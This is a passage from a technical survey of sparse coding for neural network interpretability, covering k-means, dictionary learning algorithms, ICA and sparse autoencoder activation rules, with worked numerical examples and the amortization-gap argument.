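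Quirke and colleagues added a step after TopK that sets every positive entry to 1, which makes the code binary. Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a network component's output from its input. On the language model SmolLM2-135M, the atoms of the binary versions were more interpretable on average, but the binary versions explained less variance and raised the model's prediction loss more when inserted. They also had more atoms that were active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary atom was active on over half of all tokens, while no atom of the ordinary version exceeded 10%. These frequent atoms tended to be hard to interpret, and binary codes lost their advantage in interpretability when each atom was weighted by how often it was active. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, they kept their advantage even with this weighting.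 Quirke and colleagues nevertheless write that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes".

They suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated and only moves elsewhere. Another, more ordinary explanation is that some features vary in strength, and a binary code needs extra atoms to express this. For example, to represent strengths of 2 and 4 along the horizontal axis, it could use the atom (2, 0) for both and add a second copy for the stronger one. The first copy would be active whenever the feature is, and the second would indicate only its strength. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

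### Codebooks inside networks

Researchers usually fit k-means and sparse autoencoders to the activations of a fixed network, but some networks have a vector quantizer built in. The best-known example is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. One network turns an input into vectors, the quantizer replaces each vector with its nearest codeword, and a second network reconstructs the input. All three parts learn together, so the vectors can adapt to the codebook.

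In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) applied a similar idea to existing language models. They replaced a layer's activation with the sum of the k codewords that had the highest cosine similarity to it, each with a coefficient of 1. They then continued training the whole model to predict text through this bottleneck.

In one test, a small transformer learned to predict sequences from a machine with 100 states. Its feedforward layers had only 128 neurons each, but individual codewords identified states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping in the codewords of a different state made the model predict as if the machine were in that state. With a single active codeword in every attention and feedforward block, the share of generated transitions that were valid fell from 96.8% to 63.7%. It recovered to 95.8% with 128 active codewords and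 a larger codebook.

These results describe a network that has learned to work with a codebook. When Tamkin and colleagues kept a model's parameters fixed and trained only the codebook to reconstruct activations, performance was significantly worse. The clean codewords therefore don't show that the original activations were already close to a small set of discrete vectors.

### The encoder and the dictionary tested separately

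If vector quantization does worse than sparse coding, the reason could be its atoms or its restrictive codes. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two by training dictionaries with one method and computing codes with another. They cut small color images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into patches of 6 by 6 pixels, built dictionaries of 1,600 atoms, and used the codes to classify the images. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

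| Dictionary | One active entry | Sparse coding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random image patches | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Gain-shape quantization | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The "sparse coding" encoder finds the code that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the code's absolute values. The "threshold" encoder takes the dot product of the patch with each atom, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. A ReLU sparse autoencoder has this same encoder if its encoder weights are its atoms and its biases are all equal.

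Starting from a gain-shape dictionary and a one-entry encoder, switching to a sparse coding encoder adds 7.3 points, while switching to a sparse coding dictionary loses 0.6 points. Even patches picked at random from the images make a good dictionary. On the NORB dataset of toy photographs, random patches with the sparse coding encoder reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for a dictionary trained by sparse coding.

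The simple threshold is less reliable when labeled examples are scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labeled images per class, it scored 67.7% with a sparse coding dictionary, compared with 72.6% for the sparse coding encoder. Coates and Ng also expected dictionary training to matter more for small dictionaries. Theirs had about 15 atoms per patch dimension, so almost any sensible choice of atoms would cover the data.

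The success of random patches suggests that classification accuracy is a poor measure of interpretability. A classifier can combine many atoms, so it may work well even if no single atom matches a feature. Its accuracy shows that the codes contain the information the classifier needs, but is little evidence of whether a person could interpret the atoms.

### A k-means baseline for language models

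An informal forum experiment from 2025 compared k-means with published sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. It covered two layers and used about 4,000 or 16,000 centroids to match the number of atoms in the autoencoders. K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic autoencoders with many active entries. Better autoencoders often explained over 90%.

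In the first version of the results, k-means did better, explaining up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with over 100 active atoms matched. But the k-means figures used a different definition of explained variance from the autoencoder results. Another researcher couldn't reproduce the figures and found that the total variance had also been computed without subtracting the mean, though this second mistake made little difference. The same researcher then tried GPT-2 with 3,072 atoms and got about 87% for k-means and 95% for an autoencoder with k = 32.

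The autoencoder uses 32 times as many active entries, and its 8-point advantage cuts unexplained variance by more than half, from 13% to 5%. Its code is also much larger. Identifying one of 3,072 centroids takes about 12 bits, while identifying 32 active atoms takes about 250 bits, plus the bits needed to store their coefficients.

Running k-means on random data can help test whether its high score shows that activations form clusters. The experimenter did this and tentatively reported scores of 70% to 85%, but had not checked the code and warned others not to trust the result.

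The figure can't be right for just any random data. Choosing among 16,000 centroids conveys about 14 bits. If the data are Gaussian with the same variance in all 512 directions, information theory limits the explained variance on new data to

1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) ≈ 3.7%.

Random data could score 70% or more only if its variances were very unequal or the code was wrong. Real activations do have very unequal variances. As Delisle and Tan found, one component can contain most of the total variance, and k-means can score well by quantizing a few such directions and ignoring the others. A useful control would therefore give the random data the same covariance as the activations. Measuring the error outside the dominant component would also help, since neither the Pythia nor the GPT-2 comparison reported it.

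In image data, the variances can strongly affect the centroids themselves. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), k-means on raw image patches mostly produced smooth patterns, because most of the variance in images comes from gradual changes in brightness. After whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, k-means produced edge-like patterns similar to those dictionary learning finds.

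The experimenter concluded that the comparison was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. That seems right, since high explained variance is compatible with clusters, sums of features and perhaps random data of the right shape.

### Regions or directions that combine

Participants in the forum discussion also considered what the units of meaning in an activation are. If these units are regions of activation space, k-means is a natural way to find them, and its good reconstruction is unsurprising. If they are directions that can be added together, clustering needs more centroids as the number of combinations grows. One participant suspected that small models mostly represent individual tokens, which suit clustering, while activations in larger models belong to several groups at once.

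In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tested a region-based method in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used k-means to choose starting centroids, then fitted a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes each region by a centroid and a 10-dimensional subspace around it. The method represents an activation as a centroid plus an offset within that subspace, so it records more than a code with one active entry, but the centroids can also be tested alone.

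One test looks for the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, such as which continent a city is in. Changing that part should change the model's answer accordingly. The scores for Gemma-2-2B, in percent, were:

| Information | Sparse autoencoder | Centroids and offsets | Centroids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 |
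| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 |

Adding the offsets to the region barely improves the score for the facts about places, but removing them halves the score for the position of the answer, leaving it well below the sparse autoencoder's. So the answer to the forum's question may depend on the kind of information. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less conclusive than the comparison between the last two columns, because Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixture to the benchmark's own training data and took the autoencoder scores from earlier published results.

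Centroids also worked well for steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. Steering was judged by a score that combined fluency with closeness to the intended concept. In Gemma-2-2B, moving an activation toward a centroid gave about twice the median score of adding a sparse autoencoder's atom. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. Prompting the model did better than either method.

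However, the regions didn't correspond neatly to concepts. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbors. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbor had the same theme. Happiness and surprise, for instance, had separate regions within a larger neighborhood of emotions. The list of centroids doesn't show what such neighbors have in common, whereas a code with several active entries could represent the common part with one atom and the differences with others.

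## Dictionary learning: a few atoms chosen from many

Dictionary learning represents each activation as a weighted sum of up to k atoms, with any coefficients. Atoms can overlap, so the right coefficient for one depends on which others are active. Comparing the activation with each atom separately is therefore not enough to find the best code, though it is enough for k-means.

Sparse coding is the problem of finding the best code for one activation, given a fixed dictionary. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding the atoms as well, and most algorithms for it solve the sparse coding problem repeatedly.

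A dictionary of three atoms in the plane is enough to show how the overlaps matter:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0.6, −0.8).

Each has length 1. The inner products are 0.6 for d₁ and d₂, 0.6 for d₁ and d₃, and −0.28 for d₂ and d₃. The offset is zero from here on to keep the formulas short.

### Why finding the best code is hard

For a known dictionary D, the sparse coding problem is to

minimize ‖x − Dz‖², where z has at most k non-zero entries.

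For any given set of k atoms, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients, but there are too many sets to try them all. Delisle and Tan chose 64 atoms from 3,072 for GPT-2, which can be done in more than 10¹³³ ways. The problem is also NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, credit the NP-hardness result to a 1995 paper by Natarajan.

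NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem is easy for some dictionaries. If the atoms are perpendicular, as in PCA, keeping the k largest coefficients gives the best code. The standard approximate methods also provably succeed when the atoms overlap little and the code is sparse enough.

### Greedy selection

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, picks one atom at a time. Its more careful version, orthogonal matching pursuit, works as follows:

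1. Start with no atoms, so that the residual r (the part of x still to be explained) is x itself.
2. Compute the score dⱼ·r for every atom and add the atom with the largest absolute score.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and subtract the new reconstruction from x to get the new residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are k atoms or the residual is small enough.

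For x = (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2 for d₁, 2.0 for d₂ and −0.56 for d₃. The algorithm picks d₂ with coefficient 2, which reconstructs x exactly, and stops. The score of 1.2 for d₁ came entirely from its overlap with d₂, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Using all the scores as coefficients would have made d₁ look active too.

Plain matching pursuit skips the refitting and uses each new atom's score as its coefficient. The two versions give different results for x = d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.2, 1.6), which has two active atoms. The scores are 2.2, 2.6 and 0.04, so both versions begin with d₂ and the coefficient 2.6, leaving the residual (0.64, −0.48). The scores are then 0.64, 0 and 0.77, so both versions add d₃. Plain matching pursuit leaves a small error. The orthogonal version refits the coefficients to about 2.83 for d₂ and 0.83 for d₃, which reconstructs x exactly even though it chose d₃ instead of d₁.

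Any two of the three atoms span the plane, so no algorithm could have done better here on error alone. Nelson and colleagues note more generally that several sparse codes can be equally good for the same activation, even with the dictionary fixed.

Greedy selection can also miss a better reconstruction. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3, and x = (1, 1, 0). The first two atoms reconstruct x exactly, but each scores 1, while the third scores 4/3. Orthogonal matching pursuit takes the third atom first and never drops an atom it has chosen, so with k = 2 its squared error can't go below 0.2, a tenth of the squared length of x.

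### The ℓ1 penalty

A different approach is to replace the limit on the number of non-zero entries with a penalty on their size:

minimize ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the code. Statisticians call this problem the lasso, and engineers call it basis pursuit. The new objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and efficient algorithms can minimize it.

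To see why this penalty produces exact zeros, consider a single atom d of length 1. The best coefficient is then the score u = d·x after soft thresholding, which moves it toward zero by λ and stops at zero:

S_λ(u) = u − λ if u > λ, u + λ if u < −λ, and 0 otherwise.

When an atom's score is weak, a nonzero coefficient would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error, so the coefficient is exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients would only make the coefficient smaller, because the slope of that penalty approaches zero as the coefficient does.

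The ℓ1 penalty also resolves the tie for x = (2.2, 1.6). The original code's coefficients, 1 and 2, sum to 3, while those that orthogonal matching pursuit found sum to about 3.67, so the penalty selects the original code as λ approaches zero. Favoring the smaller sum happens to give the right answer here, but x could equally have come from the other pair of atoms.

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) notes that no formula links the penalty weight λ to the number of non-zero coefficients, so users have to find a suitable value by trial. Dictionary learning also has to limit the atoms' lengths, because longer atoms with smaller coefficients would give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty.

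### Iterative soft thresholding

With several overlapping atoms, there is usually no one-step formula for the best code. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← S_{ηλ}(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz)).

The vector Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains every atom's score on the current residual. Adding η times this vector to z is a gradient step that reduces the squared error, and soft thresholding then accounts for the penalty. The step size η should be at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. For the three atoms, L is 1.72, so η = 0.5 is small enough.

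With x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The codes are:

| Update | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first update computes each atom's score on x separately, much like a one-layer encoder, and makes d₁ active by mistake. The second update subtracts the part of x that the current code reconstructs. The remaining score for d₁ is below the threshold, so its coefficient returns to zero.

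The final coefficient is 1, although 2 would reconstruct x exactly, because the penalty reduces the coefficient by λ. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of active atoms in general. Refitting the coefficients of the chosen atoms by least squares removes this shrinkage and gives 2 again.

ISTA is popular for large problems because each update takes little computation. As *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm* explains, the main work is multiplying vectors by D and its transpose. But ISTA may need many updates when atoms are similar. Mairal and colleagues found that related soft-thresholding methods were very efficient when the atoms had low correlations but much slower on learned dictionaries, whose atoms are usually highly correlated. They switched to an algorithm that follows the solution as λ changes.

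### Updating the dictionary

Given codes for all the data, the next step is to improve the atoms. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the activations, and Z the matrix whose columns are their codes. If Z is fixed, the dictionary with the lowest squared error is

D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that the inverse exists. The method of optimal directions, which Engan and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, uses this formula and then rescales the atoms to length 1. It updates the whole dictionary at once, but the matrix to invert has m rows and m columns, which becomes expensive for large dictionaries.

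K-SVD avoids the large inverse by updating one atom at a time. It also changes that atom's coefficients, which the method of optimal directions leaves alone until the next coding step. For atom j, Aharon and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect the activations that currently use atom j.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from them. Call the matrix of what remains Eⱼ.
3. Find the atom d of length 1 and the row of coefficients a that minimize ‖Eⱼ − da‖². The product da is a matrix of rank one, and a singular value decomposition gives the best one directly.
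4. Replace atom j and its coefficients with d and a.

Leaving out the activations that don't use atom j keeps the codes sparse. If step 3 included them, most would receive a non-zero coefficient for atom j.

Suppose two activations use the atom, and subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves (3, 1) and (6, 2). Both lie on the same line through the origin, so the new atom is (3, 1)/√10, its coefficients are √10 and 2√10, and the error is zero. If the two coefficients had been equal and fixed, the best update would have given both activations the same contribution, (4.5, 1.5), with a total squared error of 5.

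These atom updates can't replace the coding step, because they never add an atom to the code of an activation that didn't already use it. Convergence isn't guaranteed, because although the atom updates never raise the error, an approximate coding method might return a worse code than the previous one. Keeping the old code in such cases fixes this, though Aharon and colleagues never needed to do so in their experiments.

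Aharon and colleagues tested whether K-SVD could recover a known dictionary. They generated 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,500 data vectors, each a combination of three atoms, with varying amounts of noise. They counted an atom as found if a learned atom had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with it. K-SVD found more atoms than a competing probabilistic method, although that method came close when given more iterations and a dictionary of only 30 atoms. They gave K-SVD the correct number of atoms and the correct k, neither of which researchers know for a neural network.

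### From K-SVD back to k-means

K-SVD is named after k-means, and it reduces to k-means when each activation has one active atom with a coefficient of 1. The atoms must then be allowed any length, because the coefficient can no longer scale the reconstruction.

The coding step then simply picks the nearest atom. In the update for atom j, no other atom contributes to the activations that use it, so there is nothing to subtract and Eⱼ contains the activations themselves. The row a consists entirely of ones, and the problem becomes

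minimize Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − d‖² over the activations assigned to atom j.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean of those activations, which is the k-means update. For (3, 1) and (6, 2), the mean is (4.5, 1.5). No activation uses two atoms, so the order in which the algorithm updates the atoms makes no difference.

With several active atoms, the order in which atoms are updated matters. Aharon and colleagues tried updating all atoms in parallel from the same old codes, which gave worse solutions and typically took more than four times as many iterations.

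### Learning from large datasets

The original K-SVD algorithm goes through all the data in every round. Mairal and colleagues instead process activations one at a time or in small batches. After finding the code z of a new activation x, their algorithm adds zzᵀ to a running matrix A and xzᵀ to a running matrix B. The dictionary update needs only these two sums from past data, so the algorithm doesn't have to store the activations.

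The method of optimal directions would now compute BA⁻¹. Mairal and colleagues avoid the inverse by adjusting each atom in turn:

dⱼ ← dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ,

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B. If the result is longer than 1, the algorithm shortens it to length 1. The old codes in A and B come from earlier versions of the dictionary, but this matters less and less as the dictionary settles down. Mairal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the dictionary no longer help to first order. This need not be the best dictionary. In one demonstration, they learned a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph and used it to fill in missing parts of the picture.

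K-SVD itself can also handle language model activations. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to work in batches, used plain matching pursuit for the codes, and updated the atoms in large parallel groups, with each group using the results of the previous one. On 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, their version converged in about 8 minutes. They estimated that a standard implementation would take over 30 days.

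Many of the resulting atoms were almost identical to another atom in the same dictionary, especially at low k. Near-duplicates make a dictionary harder to interpret because very small differences between activations determine which one becomes active. Aharon and colleagues had already recommended replacing one atom of such a pair with the data vector that the dictionary represents worst. Valentin and colleagues reduced the overlap by dividing the atoms into groups and fitting each group to what the previous groups had left unexplained.

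### Image patches and the visual cortex

The method became widely known through a model of the brain. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field asked in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) whether such responses would arise from a code that preserves the information in natural images and has few active entries.

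They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each coefficient, alternating between finding the codes and taking gradient steps on the atoms. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value and log(1 + z²), and got similar results. The data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. They first applied a filter that whitens the photographs and removes the finest detail. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the 192 atoms had settled.

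Most of the atoms looked like small edges or bars, each at its own position, angle and scale. Their average width-to-length ratios and frequency ranges were roughly similar to those measured in simple cells. With the learned atoms, the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The codes were also much sparser than with random atoms. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 20 instead of 7.

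PCA's components, by contrast, covered the whole patch, and most didn't resemble any known cells. Olshausen and Field report that PCA gives identical-looking components for artificial images that have the same strength at each spatial frequency as natural images but random phases, and so no edges. PCA uses only variances and covariances, which don't show whether an image contains edges.

They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts, including overlapping patterns that weren't orthogonal, and it recovered the parts. This is more direct evidence of recovery than the edges learned from photographs, because nobody knows the "true" atoms of a photograph. K-means also finds edge-like atoms in whitened patches, so they aren't unique to sparse coding.

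Olshausen and Field used 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but their method also allows overcomplete dictionaries, which they studied in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the original theory treated biological neurons themselves as the sparse factors behind natural images. Interpretability researchers instead apply dictionary learning to the outputs of artificial neurons. In 2021, Yun and colleagues did this for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, using a dictionary that wasn't overcomplete.

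### As many atoms as dimensions: independent component analysis

If a dictionary has exactly n linearly independent atoms and the reconstruction must be perfect, each activation x has only one possible code, z = D⁻¹x. Sparse coding is then trivial, and the only remaining problem is choosing the atoms. Every such dictionary has zero reconstruction error, so this choice depends only on the penalty on the codes.

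If every atom has length 1, the absolute values of a point's coefficients add up to at least the point's length, by the triangle inequality. For the earlier points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), the total is therefore at least 2 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 10. Only the horizontal and vertical axes reach this minimum, apart from changes of order or sign, so the ℓ1 criterion finds both features. PCA's axes give a total of about 13.9.

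Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that this special case is a form of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a linear code whose entries are statistically independent. The derivation treats the penalty as a probability model. Suppose that the entries of the code are independent, each with probability density proportional to e^(−s(z)), where s is the penalty. Let W = D⁻¹, with rows wⱼ, and let N be the number of activations. With no noise, the most likely W minimizes

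Σᵢ Σⱼ s(wⱼ·xᵢ) − N log |det W|.

The determinant term keeps W, and therefore all the codes, from shrinking to zero. Gradient descent on this objective gives the learning rule that Bell and Sejnowski had published in 1995, which they derived by maximizing the information that a network's outputs carry about its inputs. When there are more atoms than dimensions, D has no inverse, so the derivation fails. Computing the likelihood then requires an intractable integral over all possible codes, which Olshausen and Field's algorithm approximates by using only the best code.

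ICA requires that at most one entry of the code be Gaussian. It can then find the axes even when the entries have equal variance, which PCA cannot do. If all the entries are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so every set of perpendicular axes fits equally well.

According to *σ-PCA* (2023), maximizing sparsity is one way of maximizing non-Gaussianity. The result can differ from that of a search for independence. For example, if the data consist of the equally likely points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the ℓ1 penalty selects the horizontal and vertical axes, with one active coefficient per point. These coefficients are dependent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. Along the two diagonals, the coefficients are independent, because each is ±1/√2 and all four combinations are equally likely, but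 neither is ever zero. The sparse solution is more plausible if the features are rarely active, but that is an assumption this example can't test.

Standard ICA algorithms usually whiten the data and require the rows of W to be perpendicular and of length 1, which is impossible with more than n rows. Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (2011), replaced this requirement with a reconstruction error, weighted by c:

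minimize (c/N) Σᵢ ‖WᵀWxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + Σᵢ Σⱼ g(wⱼ·xᵢ),

where g is a smooth version of the absolute value. For whitened data, the average reconstruction error equals ‖WᵀW − I‖², so it measures how far W is from meeting the old requirement. With at most n atoms, letting c grow without limit gives standard ICA again. With more atoms, the objective still works, and training is much faster than with an earlier overcomplete method. For six times as many atoms as dimensions, it took about an hour instead of two days.

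This is also the objective of an autoencoder with a linear encoder W, a decoder Wᵀ and a sparsity penalty. Le and colleagues show that it matches sparse coding if one ignores the limit on the atoms' lengths and requires the code to be Wx. But fixing the code at Wx removes the search for one. If the rows of W are the three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃, the code for (1.2, 1.6) is the raw scores 1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, whereas matching pursuit uses only d₂.

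## How sparse autoencoders differ from dictionary learning

A sparse autoencoder has the same kind of decoder as dictionary learning and is also designed to produce a sparse code, but it computes the code with one trained layer instead of searching for it. This makes it fast enough to encode hundreds of millions of activations. But for some activations, a single layer can't return the best code, however long it trains.

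### One layer in place of a search

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes the two problems in the same form. Dictionary learning chooses the dictionary D, the offset b and a separate code zᵢ for each activation so as to

minimize Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − (Dzᵢ + b)‖² + 2λ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ), where zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and every atom has length 1.

Because the coefficients can't be negative here, their sum is the ℓ1 norm. A standard sparse autoencoder minimizes the same quantity with one more constraint:

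zᵢ = ReLU(Exᵢ + c).

E is an m-by-n matrix of encoder weights and c is a vector of m biases. Dictionary learning can fit m new numbers to each activation. The autoencoder uses the same E and c for every activation, which is more restrictive, but encoding a new activation takes only a single matrix multiplication.

This form of encoder is closely related to ISTA. With no offset, the first ISTA update from z = 0 is S_{ηλ}(ηDᵀx). If coefficients can't be negative, soft thresholding becomes subtraction followed by ReLU, so the update is

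z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ).

This is a sparse autoencoder's encoder with E = ηDᵀ and all biases equal to −ηλ. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, derived the connection to explain why the simple threshold encoder of Coates and Ng worked so well. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) gives a short version of the derivation, with a step size of 1. Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, pointed out that the threshold encoder is a ReLU autoencoder whose units all share one bias.

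For the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 1, one ISTA step of size 1 gives the code (0.2, 1, 0), while the full search ends at (0, 1, 0). Training can improve on this first step, because E doesn't have to equal Dᵀ and the biases can differ, but it can't add the later steps that remove d₁.

### Shrinkage

The ℓ1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the offset is zero and λ = 0.5. For the point (2, 0), the loss is (2 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1.5 instead of 2. Similarly, the coefficients for (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) become 3.5, 0.5 and 2.5 instead of 4, 1 and 3.

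A ReLU encoder with E = Dᵀ and biases of −0.5 computes these codes. No other dictionary or codes give a lower loss with a zero offset, so this is one of the cases Dorrell mentions in which a standard autoencoder solves the dictionary learning problem exactly. The shrinkage therefore comes from the loss's penalty on the coefficients, not from the encoder. With biases of zero, the same encoder would reconstruct all four points perfectly, but the total loss would rise from 9 to 10 because the coefficients would add up to 10 instead of 8.

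The squared errors add up to 1, which leaves 1/17 of the variance unexplained, or about 6%. The relative strengths also change, because the weakest activation loses half its coefficient while the strongest loses an eighth. Longer atoms would compensate for the smaller coefficients, but the atoms must have length 1.

Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduce shrinkage by separating the choice of active atoms from the estimate of their coefficients. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders do not use an ℓ1 penalty.

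### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

All three rules start from the same scores, Ex + c. The last column gives their codes for (1.2, 1.6) if E = Dᵀ, with a bias of −1 for ReLU and no bias for the others:

| Rule | What happens to the scores | What controls sparsity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | negative scores become zero | an ℓ1 penalty | (0.2, 1, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | scores up to the threshold become zero, the rest stay as they are | a penalty on the number of active atoms | (0, 2, 0) |
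| TopK, k = 1 | all but the largest become zero | the choice of k | (0, 2, 0) |

ReLU doesn't produce very sparse codes on its own. When Johnson and Corcoran trained a ReLU autoencoder with six atoms on three-dimensional Gaussian data, it learned three pairs of opposite atoms, so half of the atoms were active for any input.

JumpReLU's penalty is hard to optimize because it counts active atoms. A small change in a weight usually leaves that count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training uses an approximate gradient instead.

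TopK doesn't need a sparsity penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, using the decoder's atoms as the encoder weights. They modeled it on a sparse coding algorithm that alternates between choosing the k atoms with the largest scores and refitting their coefficients by least squares. Their autoencoder chooses the atoms only once and replaces the exact refitting with a gradient step during training.

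A low k can leave many atoms unused. Early in training, the encoder selects the same few atoms for whole groups of inputs, as in k-means, and the others receive no gradient and never improve. For images of handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey addressed this by starting with k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Classification worked slightly better when they kept somewhat more than k entries in each code.

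### The data that suit each rule

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the regions of activation space in which an atom is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can respond to one group of activations and no others only if a flat boundary separates that group from the rest. With TopK, an atom is active only if its score is among the k highest, which gives more flexible regions that separate groups by their direction from the origin. However, TopK uses the same number of atoms for every input, which suits data in which every group varies along the same number of dimensions.

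They tested both points on artificial clusters. In the first test, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate the inner ones from the rest. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well single atoms identified a cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did similarly on both, but not very well.

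The second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, each varying along a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for the more complicated clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE for such data. It measures the squared distance from an activation to each of m learned prototypes and converts the distances into non-negative coefficients that add to 1, most of them zero. Some of its atoms identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. On activations from the image network DINOv2, its best atoms also matched the image classes more closely than the best atoms of the other three autoencoders did.

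These tests favor methods that resemble clustering, because only one group is present at a time. As the factor that multiplies SpaDE's distances grows, its code approaches 1 for the nearest prototype and 0 for the others, as in k-means. The results are good evidence that the activation rule affects what an autoencoder can find, but they don't show which rule is best when an activation is a sum of many features. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

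### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is the loss from computing codes with one fixed encoder instead of solving for the best code for each input. The three-atom dictionary is enough to prove that this gap can't always be zero.

Suppose the data are 0, d₁, 2d₂ and 2d₃. Each needs at most one active atom. The atoms satisfy d₂ + d₃ = 1.2d₁, so 1.2d₁ is halfway between 2d₂ and 2d₃.

Let s(x) be the encoder's score for the first atom, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a bias. With ReLU, the atom is active when s(x) is positive. The atom should be inactive at 0 and active at d₁, so s(0) ≤ 0 and s(d₁) > 0. The score therefore rises along the line from 0 through d₁, and s(1.2d₁) is also positive. But 1.2d₁ is the midpoint of 2d₂ and 2d₃, so s(1.2d₁) is the average of s(2d₂) and s(2d₃). At least one of these must then be positive, which makes the first atom active on 2d₂ or 2d₃, where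 it should be inactive.

This holds for any weights and any bias, so more training can't help. JumpReLU has the same problem, because it only replaces zero with another threshold. TopK with k = 1 avoids the problem by comparing the atoms' scores. With E = Dᵀ, the second atom has the highest score on 2d₂, so TopK correctly keeps only that atom.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. They assumed conditions under which a search could recover every code with up to k active features, where k is at least 2. Their proof is by contradiction:

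1. Suppose a ReLU encoder without biases returns the right code for every such input.
2. When only the first feature is active, the first atom's score must equal that feature's strength.
3. When only the second feature is active, the first atom's score must be zero or negative.
4. When both are active, these scores add up, and the total must again equal the first feature's strength. The second feature must therefore contribute exactly zero.
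5. The same is true of every pair, so each atom's encoder weights give a zero score to every other atom. This requires m independent directions, but the activations have only n dimensions, and n is less than m.

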